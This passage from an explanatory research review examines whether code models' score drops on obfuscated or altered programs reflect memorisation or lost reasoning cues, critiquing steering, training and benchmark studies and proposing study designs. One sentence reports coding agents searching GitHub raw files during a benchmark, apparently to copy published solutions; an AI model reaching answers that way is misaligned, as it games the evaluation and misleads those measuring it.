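This remedy adds almost no knowledge, because the analysis doesn't work out the answer. But it does identify the lines that can affect the result, which is useful in a program full of dead code. To test whether this information was enough by itself, the researchers also named the relevant parts in the prompt. That recovered less than steering in seven of eight comparisons, so the information alone doesn't explain the gains. Naming the parts sometimes even lowered scores, as when DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 80.2% to 68.0% on one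 benchmark.

### How much of the score comes back

The main test used Java versions of HumanEval and CruxEval and four kinds of obfuscation: renaming, dead code, control-flow flattening and extra layers of function calls. Each question gave the model a program and a check such as `vowelsCount("ACEDY") == 3`, and asked whether the check was true or false. These are the Pass@1 scores:

| Model and benchmark | Original | Obfuscated | Obfuscated, steered | Share of loss recovered |
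|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 76.5% | 64.0% | 77.4% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CruxEval | 83.1% | 71.4% | 80.4% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, HumanEval | 77.7% | 68.3% | 74.9% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, CruxEval | 79.0% | 66.9% | 70.3% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HumanEval | 94.6% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CruxEval | 92.1% | 86.5% | 91.1% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, HumanEval | 90.3% | 80.2% | 87.3% | 71% |
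| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, CruxEval | 91.6% | 81.1% | 86.2% | 49% |

Steering helped in every case and often recovered most of the loss. Since it taught the models nothing, they must already have had much of the ability these questions require.

It is less clear that surface cues had been distracting the models from using it. The paper doesn't report how steering affects scores on the *original* programs. If steering raised those scores by several points too, much of the "recovery" would be a general improvement. The first row is weak evidence of this, because Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better on obfuscated HumanEval programs with steering than on the originals without it.

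Steering may also work partly by making the model write out more of its reasoning. Among Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers, the share with a substantial explanation rose from 65.0% on original code to 70.8% on obfuscated code and 76.3% with steering. The researchers argue that better focus matters more than length, since wrong answers came with longer explanations than right ones. Steering the model towards randomly chosen lines would help to test this, because an equal rise in scores would mean that the choice of lines was not what mattered.

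Renaming caused almost three-quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's average loss on HumanEval. It lowered the score from 76.5% to 40.2%, and steering brought it back to 78.3%. This looks like the clearest case of a model that could reason but had lost its cues, though steering may have restored usable answers as well as better reasoning. Random guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions right, so failed reasoning alone can't explain a score of 40.2%. The model may have favoured one answer, or given answers that the scorer couldn't read. Wrong responses were indeed malformed far more often than correct ones.

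Two Qwen models did worse on a harder task, which was to list, in order, the statements that a program would execute. They scored between 36.5 and 49.2 out of 100 even on original code. Obfuscation lowered these scores by only two to four points, and steering recovered 49% to 80% of the loss. So a model can often judge a check correctly without being able to reproduce the full execution.

### When the right line is still hard to read

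CodeSteer involves no training on obfuscated programs, so it can't have made the models familiar with them. The researchers did develop it around four kinds of obfuscation, though, and then tried four more on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The model scored 73.8% on the original programs:

| New transformation | Obfuscated | Obfuscated, steered |
|---|---|---|
| False branches behind conditions that always come out the same way | 63.8% | 71.3% |
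| Loops rewritten in another form | 67.5% | 74.6% |
| Arithmetic and logic rewritten | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Branches swapped and condition negated | 71.1% | 70.8% |

Each transformation has about 80 questions, so one question changes the score by more than a percentage point. The split still makes sense, because steering helps when the difficulty lies in finding or connecting the relevant lines and can't help much when a single line has become harder to understand.

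The arithmetic rewriting can turn `a + b` into `(a ^ b) + 2 * (a & b)`, where `^` and `&` compare the binary digits of the two numbers. For 5 and 3, the result is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. A model can pay full attention to this line and still get it wrong. The steering results are no evidence that the model had an unused ability here, and intrinsic difficulty is a better explanation for the loss. Swapped branches also caused much of the trouble in the early experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, but here they lowered the score by fewer than three points, so steering had little loss to recover.

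### Learning from pairs of clear and obfuscated code

Training can change a model much more than steering can. In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small code models from scratch on data that included obfuscated programs. They collected about 55 million pairs of original and renamed files in seven languages. For example, `total_price(prices)` might become `FUNC_0(VAR_0)`. The renaming replaced up to 90% of the names, including those of imported libraries in about a quarter of the pairs.

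In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a file. ObscuraCoder does this too, but many of its training examples contain the original and renamed versions of a program, one after the other, with a special marker between them to indicate the direction. If the renamed version comes first, the model has to work out from the structure that, for example, a running sum over `VAR_0` might be a total of prices. In the other direction, it has to replace each name consistently.

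Paul and colleagues compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size, from 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both kinds trained on about 272 billion tokens. Here are the Pass@1 scores of the largest pair:

| Test | Ordinary pre-training | ObscuraCoder | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems, unaltered (MultiPL-E) | 19.2% | 26.3% | 37% |
| Variables renamed (ReCode, average of three kinds) | 25.6% | 35.5% | 39% |
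| Operands swapped (ReCode) | 36.2% | 47.6% | 32% |
| `for` loops changed to `while` (ReCode) | 34.1% | 44.9% | 31% |
| Dead code added (ReCode) | 10.2% | 17.0% | 67% |

The gains extend beyond renaming, the only kind of obfuscation in the training data. A model that had only got used to names like `VAR_0` shouldn't have improved this much on swapped operands or added dead code.

But the model also improved by 37% on ordinary Python problems, so it is hard to conclude that it relies less on surface cues. A generally better model would do better on altered code as well. The average gain on ReCode's syntax changes was larger than the gain on unaltered Python in the 491-million-parameter model (77% against 52%), but smaller in the 255-million and 1.2-billion ones. MultiPL-E and ReCode also test the models in different ways. Each model's drop from unaltered to altered versions of the same tasks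 would be a direct measure, but the paper doesn't give the unaltered ReCode scores needed to calculate it.

The objective may not be the only cause of the gains. Paul and colleagues deliberately kept code from research projects and accepted solutions to programming contests in the paired data. They trained the ordinary models on two passes over a separately filtered collection of code. Some of ObscuraCoder's advantage could therefore come from training on different or more varied programs.

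A comparison with DOBF, an older training method, suggests that learning to guess names accounts for only a small part of ObscuraCoder's gain. DOBF uses the same pairs as ObscuraCoder, but the model learns only to list the original names that belong in an obfuscated program. On ReCode's syntax changes, the largest ordinary model scored 26.2%, the DOBF version 29.1% and ObscuraCoder 36.0%. The comparison is uneven, though, because DOBF learns from far fewer tokens when it trains only on the list of names and not on the code itself.

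Paul and colleagues also trained the finished ordinary models on another 8 billion tokens of paired code. This hardly helped, with the largest model's score on ReCode's syntax changes rising only from 26.2% to 26.9%. This short extra training might have been enough if ordinary models already had the ability and only needed to rely less on surface cues, so ObscuraCoder seems to have learned something during its much longer training. However, the amounts of training were very different, since ObscuraCoder saw 88 billion tokens of obfuscated and paired code, eleven times as many.

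### Training a model to obfuscate, then asking for the reverse

In *Using Contrastive Learning to Improve Two-Way Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025), the group behind *The Code Barrier*, tried a different test of understanding. They argue that just as someone who understands multiplication also understands division, a model that can turn `userIndex` into `i` should be able to suggest a meaningful name for `i` without being trained to do so.

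In one study, researchers fine-tuned models to obfuscate Java programs by renaming variables, adding dead code or encrypting text strings. On average, 66.1% of the renamed programs still worked, compared with 46.5% of those with dead code and 17.5% of those with encrypted strings. When asked to reverse the changes, the fine-tuned models never succeeded and mostly returned the obfuscated program almost unchanged.

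The researchers then used contrastive fine-tuning, which trains a model on a mix of three tasks: judging whether an original program and its obfuscated version do the same thing, recognising pairs of programs that do different things, and writing obfuscated code as before. Although the training never included restoring a program, GPT-4.1-mini could now reverse renaming in 52% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 51% and a Qwen code model in 39%, choosing sensible names such as `sumDigits` and `currentCount`. The other open models barely improved.

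Nikiema and colleagues call this a breakthrough in two-way reasoning, but the 0% starting point probably exaggerates the improvement. Models in their earlier study could restore some renamed programs without special training. Fine-tuning on a single instruction may simply have taught the models to produce obfuscated code whatever the prompt asked for. Two-thirds of the contrastive examples were yes-or-no questions, which may have kept the models responsive to other instructions. If mixing in unrelated yes-or-no questions worked equally well, comparing programs wouldn't explain the improvement. The contrastive version also used three times as many training examples and showed the models original and obfuscated code side by side.

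Restoring names is also a poor test of whether a model has stopped relying on surface cues, because choosing `sumDigits` requires familiarity with what programmers usually call such a function. Removing dead code only requires working out which lines have no effect, but none of the models could do it after contrastive training. They couldn't reverse string encryption either, though the training data included both transformations. The researchers report no test on a transformation that was absent from that data.

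### Hints from a program's possible paths

Feng et al. gave models information about what a program does as well as how it looks. They used KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, which runs a program with symbols instead of actual inputs and records the conditions that lead to each path through the code. For a function that returns x + 1 when x is positive and x − 1 otherwise, KLEE finds two paths, x > 0 and x ≤ 0, and can produce a test input for each, such as 5 and −2.

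Starting from 170 C programs, they fine-tuned three models to restore the original code after one of four transformations. One version of each model saw only pairs of obfuscated and original code. The other also received KLEE's path conditions, statistics and test inputs, both in training and in the final test. These are GPT-4.1-mini's scores for preserving behaviour, out of 100:

| Transformation | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on code | Fine-tuned with KLEE data |
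|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rewritten | 47.1 | 86.1 | 94.7 |
| Branch conditions rewritten | 39.9 | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Control flow flattened | 39.1 | 71.8 | 79.0 |
| Conditions that are always true or always false | 52.3 | 61.7 | 68.0 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the code pairs. The KLEE data added another six to nine points, and the other two models also scored higher with it on every transformation.

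Feng et al. based these scores on how many test cases KLEE generated for the original and restored programs, so they don't measure behaviour directly. A restored function that returned x + 2 instead of x + 1 would still have two paths, so it could get a full score. The KLEE data in the prompt also included the number of paths in the original program, which is very close to what the score checks. Models could therefore have gained the extra points by matching that number, without recovering the program's behaviour any better.

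Results are mixed on a simpler measure, whether the restored code compiles. Adding KLEE data lowered the compile rate in four of the twelve combinations of model and transformation, although the abstract reports consistent improvement across models. Ministral's rate on always-true and always-false conditions fell from 51.5% to 33.3%. Each rate comes from only about 33 programs.

Even with better scoring, this remedy would still give the model extra knowledge. KLEE analysed the *original* program, so the hints came from the code the model had to recover. Someone trying to understand an obfuscated program wouldn't normally have the original code.

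The study tested each fine-tuned model only on the transformation it was trained on. Fine-tuning on code pairs raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on rewritten arithmetic by 39 points, but the model may mainly have learned to reverse the rewrites that one tool produces, such as turning `(a * 4 + 4) / 4` back into `a + 1`. Training a model on flattened code and testing it on rewritten arithmetic, and the reverse, would show how much of the gain transfers to a different transformation.

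## How to separate memorised patterns from transferable reasoning

Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and 45% after obfuscation. The 15-point drop could come from lost recall, lost familiarity, lost information, added difficulty, a faulty transformation, or a mixture. Repeating the same test on more tasks would measure the drop more precisely but wouldn't show how much each cause contributed.

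Statistical tests don't solve this problem either. The test that Djiré and colleagues use can show that models are more sensitive to changes on one benchmark than on another, but it can't show why. To find the cause, researchers need comparisons where the five explanations predict different results.

To find the cause, researchers need comparisons for which the five explanations predict different results.

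### Comparing exposed tasks with held-out tasks

One such comparison uses two sets of tasks. The exposed tasks were probably in the model's training data, and the held-out tasks didn't exist until after its training data ended. Researchers obfuscate both sets in the same way and subtract one drop from the other:

Difference in differences = (exposed original − exposed obfuscated) − (held-out original − held-out obfuscated)

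Here is an invented example:

| Tasks | Original | Obfuscated | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Held-out | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

The difference in differences is 7 points. The model can't have memorised the held-out tasks, so its 8-point drop on them must have another cause. If obfuscation also lowers the score on the exposed tasks by 8 points for that reason, the other 7 points lost on those tasks come from having seen them or their projects in training.

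*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applied this method, which comes from econometrics, to ordinary language models. It defines memorisation as the causal effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. The researchers observed the Pythia models throughout training, so they could compare each model's predictions before and after it saw a text. They found stronger and longer-lasting memorisation in larger models. Outsiders can't make this comparison with a commercial model, so they have to use other tasks to estimate how well it would have done on the exposed tasks if it hadn't seen them.

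Comparing score drops on exposed and held-out tasks can separate memorisation from reasoning only if obfuscation itself makes both sets harder by the same amount. If the exposed tasks come from large, old projects and the held-out tasks from small, new ones, and renaming makes code in large projects harder to follow, scores on the exposed tasks will fall further even if the model has memorised nothing. Matching the two sets by project, length and type of task reduces this risk.

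A low starting score can also distort the result. Suppose memorisation has no effect, and obfuscation halves the model's odds of success (passes per failure) on both sets. Exposed tasks that start at 60% fall to about 43%, a loss of 17 points. Held-out tasks that start at 10% fall to about 5%, a loss of 5 points. The difference in differences is still 12 points.

Comparing odds instead of points would give the right answer in this example, since the odds halve in both sets. But researchers don't usually know in advance whether obfuscation lowers scores by a constant number of points or lowers the odds by a constant factor. Choosing two sets on which the model scores similarly before obfuscation is safer.

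A positive result could also reflect either recall of a particular solution or familiarity with the project. To separate these, researchers could split the held-out tasks into new issues in old projects and issues in new projects. The model can't have memorised a fix for either, so if obfuscation lowers its score more on the old projects, familiarity with those projects is a likely reason.

General familiarity is harder to detect. A common name like `total` helps a model in both old and new code, so the subtraction removes the effect. A difference of zero would be evidence against memorisation of the exposed tasks, but the model could still depend heavily on common names.

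### How many tasks this takes

Four scores go into the calculation, and each has its own random error. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If every score came from a separate group of tasks, the number of tasks behind each score would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 784

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The 4 is the number of scores, and 0.25 is the variance of a pass-or-fail result at a pass rate of 50%, where the variance is highest. At a pass rate of 20%, about 500 tasks per score would be enough.

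Pairing reduces this number. The original and obfuscated versions of a task share most of their difficulty, so researchers can subtract the two results task by task. A task that the model fails in both versions then contributes zero, however hard it is. In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the formula for comparing two models on the same questions shows why this helps, and it applies equally to two versions of a task:

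Var(original − obfuscated) = Var(original) + Var(obfuscated) − 2 Cov(original, obfuscated)

The covariance is high when the model tends to pass both versions or fail both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance when each model answers each question once. If pairing two versions of a task also halves the variance, about 390 exposed and 390 held-out tasks would be enough.

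Running the model several times on each task further reduces the variance of its score. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four runs per task halve the variance compared with one run, but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it, because the rest depends on which tasks are in the benchmark.

Averaging works especially well alongside pairing. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison of two models needs a gap of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

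Held-out tasks are usually scarce. *DSEffi-Bench* has only 96 newer tasks, so it presents its comparison of old and new tasks only as a sensitivity check. Without pairing, a comparison with 96 held-out tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, even with unlimited exposed tasks. Chen and colleagues' repository experiment, which has 110 newer tasks, found a difference in differences of 11.2 points, with a margin of error of about ±12 points if the analysis ignores pairing.

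Tasks from the same project also tend to resemble each other, so they give less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. Offsetting that increase would take nine times as many tasks. This matters for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 projects.

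*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for these calculations that handles both pairing and grouped tasks. In its re-analysis of a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Changing the right answer

Researchers can also change what the program should return, so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. The stale-output test by Le and colleagues does this for short Python programs, and *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same idea to maths questions. Two benchmarks from 2026 do something similar for whole repositories.

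In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 100 Python projects and kept 14 whose tests they could run and trace. They hid a unit test's expected value and had models work it out from the code. In one question, a climate-modelling library creates a grid from 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes, and the model has to follow the code through several files to find the array's shape, (90, 180, 1).

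A language-model tool then changed the inputs and ran the test. If the old expected value was now wrong, the tool replaced it with the value the program produced. The names and the rest of the code stayed the same.

The researchers tested seven models on 858 questions. In one condition, the model received exactly the files that the test uses. In the other, it received files that a keyword search had found. These are the Pass@1 scores with up to 10,000 tokens of code:

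| Model | Right files: old → new inputs | Searched files: old → new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% → 65.0% | 58.5% → 57.2% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6% → 58.8% | 54.1% → 51.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.4% → 58.4% | 53.9% → 51.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% → 56.3% | 50.7% → 49.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% → 45.9% | 40.4% → 39.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% → 42.0% | 36.0% → 34.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% → 43.8% | 34.1% → 34.6% |

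With the right files, every model did worse on the new inputs, by an average of 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on memorisation.

This design rules out lost names as a cause, because the names didn't change, but it doesn't rule out added difficulty. The tool had to design "a more complex test case", with edge cases and different types of data, so the new questions were probably harder. In one example, the rewritten test passes invalid settings to a function, and the model has to notice that they are invalid.

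The average drop with searched files was only 1.2 points, which also fits poorly with recall. A memorised answer should help most when some of the code needed to work it out is missing, so the gap between old and new inputs should have been at least as large with searched files as with the right ones. The right files may be better at triggering a memory, but harder inputs seem the more natural explanation, because extra steps matter most when the model can see enough code to follow them.

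Counting old answers would help to settle this, but the paper sorts errors into bad formatting, confusion between a name and its value, and wrong values. These categories don't separate old answers from other mistakes.

### Changing the names and inputs together

Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, built a similar benchmark with a similar name, RepoReason. It has 2,492 questions from seven Python libraries, and the models answer them as agents that can search and read the code but not edit it.

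In a method the researchers call execution-driven mutation, a language model rewrites each test, changing both its appearance and its inputs. The model also replaces the test's checks with print statements, so that running the new test shows the correct values, and then turns those values back into checks. The researchers keep the new test only if it runs, passes and still makes the same calls to the library.

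For example, a published test for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, solves 2 sin x − cos x = 0, and the answer is atan(1/2), the angle whose tangent is 1/2. Changing the equation to 3 sin x − 2 cos x = 0 changes the answer to atan(2/3). A model that still answers atan(1/2) is probably repeating the published test. If it answers correctly, it has adapted to the new numbers, although it may have used trigonometry instead of reading SymPy's code.

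The rewrite also replaces `x` with `probe`, defined as `x*(S.One + S.Zero)`. This equals `x`, but the agent has to work that out. If the agent fails, the cause could be the new numbers, the new name or the extra expression.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of these rewrites on one model, DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus. Its score fell 12.19 points, from 73.15% on the original tests to 60.96% on the rewritten ones. They also report a "pairwise memorization rate" of 10.71%, the share of tasks that the model solved in the original version but not in the rewritten one.

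These figures can't describe the same set of tasks. If the model newly failed 10.71% of the tasks, its score could have fallen by at most 10.71 points, and by less if it also newly solved some. The two scores probably come from different sets of tasks, so part of the drop may be due to the difference in tasks.

The name "memorization rate" is also too strong, because factors other than memorisation can raise the rate. An agent that had memorised nothing and had an 80% chance of solving each task in either version would pass the original and fail the rewrite on 16% of tasks (0.8 × 0.2) by chance. The experiments used settings that reduce this randomness, but harder inputs would also raise the rate. Reporting how often the model failed the original and passed the rewrite would at least show how much of the rate could be due to chance.

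A better design would give each test four versions, combining old or new names with old or new inputs. If scores fell only when the inputs changed, the likely causes would be recalled outputs or harder inputs. If they fell only when the names changed, the cause would have to be something about the names. If recalling outputs depends on familiar names, renaming should lower scores more on old inputs than on new ones.

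For each question, RepoReason counts the lines of code that affect the answer, the steps the program executes, and the separate values that feed into the result. Comparing these counts before and after a rewrite could help to check whether the new version is harder. The check would be imperfect, because none of the counts predicts accuracy well. The strongest correlation, −0.234, would account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

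### Using ordinary changes instead of strange ones

A name like `lIIlIIll` could lower a model's score just because it is hard to read. To test whether unusual code causes a drop, researchers can make ordinary changes that a programmer might make.

Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, made eight kinds of behaviour-preserving change to HumanEval-Java-Bug, a set of 164 short Java programs containing deliberate bugs. For example, they turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop or wrote `b == a` instead of `a == b`. When they changed names, they changed only one per program and used language models to pick a replacement that would look natural in context, such as `count` for `temp`.

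They tested five older models that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair bugs, two from the PLBART family and three from the CodeT5 family. The table leaves out one kind of change because it applied to only seven programs. The Pass@10 scores are averages over the five models:

| Change | Altered programs | Pass@10, before → after | Relative change, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 100 | 20.8% → 9.7% | −50% to −57% |
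| Rename the method | 149 | 23.0% → 21.7% | −3% to −8% |
| Rename a parameter | 162 | 22.0% → 21.8% | −6% to +5% |
| Swap `for` and `while` loops | 142 | 24.1% → 22.1% | −5% to −17% |
| Swap the sides of a comparison | 603 | 20.9% → 18.9% | −7% to −14% |
| Add a line that prints a message | 173 | 21.6% → 20.8% | −10% to +2% |
| Add code that catches errors | 114 | 21.8% → 16.1% | −10% to −43% |

Renaming one local variable cut the models' scores by more than half, although the new name was meant to look natural. The true drop may be larger, because the published scores may have been miscalculated. With 100 programs, every score should be a whole percentage, but they include 14.53% and 6.54%. All ten scores for this change are consistent with mistakenly adding the number of repaired programs to the total of 100. For example, 17/117 is 14.53% and 7/107 is 6.54%. If this error was made, the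 first model's score actually fell from 17% to 7%, and the relative drops for the five models were between 58% and 63%.

Strange-looking names therefore can't be the only reason that renaming hurts performance. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely heavily on naming patterns from their training. They chose this benchmark partly because it is less likely than older ones to have leaked into training data, so the models seem unlikely to be recalling these particular programs.

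But familiarity doesn't explain why renaming a parameter made almost no difference. The researchers chose new parameter names in the same way, and a function's parameters seem at least as important as its local variables. They also removed any program in which a change had altered the buggy line, so the renamed variable presumably doesn't appear on the line the model has to fix. That makes the large effect of renaming it more surprising.

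A natural-looking new name can also be wrong. The name `temp` implies very little about a variable, but `count` is misleading if the variable doesn't count anything.

The second-largest drop may come from a fault in the transformation that adds error handling. The paper's example turns `int r = f(s);` into `try { int r = f(s); } catch (Exception e) {}`. In Java, `r` then exists only inside the `try` block, so any later line that uses it won't compile. The empty `catch` block can also hide an error that the program should report. If some altered programs have these problems, even a correct repair would fail the tests. Running the known fix in every altered program would reveal these faults.

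*HEJ-Robust* has no version with meaningless names to compare with the natural ones. Testing the same model on both versions of each program would show how much further the score falls when the names are meaningless. If meaningless names lowered the score by 15 points and true synonyms lowered it by 5, the other 10 would come from lost information and harder reading. The 5-point drop would probably reflect familiarity, provided the renaming had introduced no faults.

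### Comparing a model's patch with the published one

Another approach is to look for memorised text in the model's answers. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that some answers to questions about software projects were nearly word-for-word copies of accepted Stack Overflow answers, which is hard to explain without recall. A correct answer that doesn't resemble the published one is less informative.

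*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for coding agents. The benchmark includes 70 tasks in which the agent reorganises code without changing its behaviour, and 90 in which it writes tests. The reorganisation tasks come from changes that developers had already published, so models may have trained on the solutions.

For each correct answer, they compared the lines the agent added with the lines added in the reference solution. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of lines found in both patches by the number of distinct lines across the two. If each patch adds four lines and two are the same, there are six distinct lines, so the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Identical patches score 1.

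Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 on the reorganisation tasks, and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. On the test-writing tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues see no clear evidence of memorisation but acknowledge this doesn't prove its absence.

The patches in the reorganisation tasks overlap more than the paper suggests. It describes similarity scores of 0.35 and 0.51 as meaning that a third to a half of the added lines are shared. But if two patches are equally long, a score of 0.35 means that about half of the added lines in each also appear in the other, and 0.51 means about two-thirds.

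An average can also hide copying. If a quarter of Claude's patches were exact copies and the rest averaged 0.35, the overall average would still be 0.51. The paper says memorisation would produce a cluster of patches with scores near 1, but it reports only averages, so readers can't tell whether such a cluster exists.

High similarity wouldn't necessarily mean recall either. Most of the reorganisation tasks specify how other code must call the new version, and some are mainly mass renaming, so programmers working independently would write many of the same lines. Comparing patches for held-out tasks, or patches by two engineers who hadn't seen each other's work, would show how much overlap to expect without memorisation.

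Low similarity doesn't rule out familiarity either. A model might remember where the change belongs and how the developers approached it, but write the code differently. It could even reproduce a remembered solution with different variable names. For example, `total += price` and `amount += p` do the same thing but don't count as a matching line.

The agents could also copy from the internet, which is a separate problem from memorisation. Raghavendra and colleagues found that two models searched GitHub's raw files in 4 of 210 attempts, and all four attempts failed.

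### What each design can exclude

The table shows which explanations each design can exclude as the cause of the effect it measures:

| Design | Recall | Familiarity | Lost information | Added difficulty | Faulty transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One before-and-after drop | No | No | No | No | No |
| Difference in differences | No | General familiarity only | Yes, if equal in both sets | Yes, if equal in both sets | Yes, if equal in both sets |
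| New inputs, old names | No | Familiar names only | Yes | Only if the new inputs take no more work | Mostly, because running the code gives the answers |
| Ordinary changes | No | No | Only with true synonyms | Strange-looking code only | No |
| Similarity to the published fix | Exact copying only, with a held-out baseline | No | No | No | No |

Designs marked "No" under recall can still provide some evidence about it. If performance drops no more on exposed tasks than on held-out ones in a large, well-matched sample, recall can't explain much of the drop. If a model gives the old answer to a new input, recall is the most likely cause.

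A study that combined the designs could work like this:

1. Choose about 390 exposed and 390 held-out tasks, matched by project, length and type. This is enough to detect a 10-point difference if pairing halves the variance and the tasks come from many projects. The model should solve roughly the same share of each set before any changes, ideally between 30% and 70%.
2. Write four versions of each task by combining old or new names with old or new inputs. Use true synonyms for the new names. Then add a fifth version with old inputs and meaningless names that are easy to tell apart.
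3. Run a known correct solution on every version and make sure that it passes. Count the steps that the program executes for the old and new inputs, and replace any inputs that take much more work.
4. Have programmers who don't know the projects try a sample of the original and altered versions.
5. Run the model several times on each version, with the same limits on tokens and actions and no internet access. Record how many tokens it uses as well as whether it passes.
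6. Calculate the difference in differences separately for each kind of change, in both points and odds. Pair the results by task and allow for tasks from the same project.
7. Search the answers for old outputs, original names that the prompt didn't contain, and lines copied from the published solution. Use the held-out tasks to estimate how often these turn up by coincidence.

Bug-fixing tasks often have no single input to change, so researchers could change what the repaired program should do and rewrite the tests to match. If the published fix makes `total_price` skip negative prices, the new task could require an error message instead. A model whose code still skips them is probably following the published fix.

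If renaming lowers scores more on the exposed tasks, and old outputs or original names keep appearing there, recall is the most likely cause. Without those outputs or names, familiarity with the projects would be more plausible. If true synonyms lower scores equally on both sets of tasks, and the known solutions still pass, the model probably depends on common names. If only the meaningless names lower scores, they probably removed useful information or made the code harder to follow. The programmers' results would help show whether people have the same trouble.
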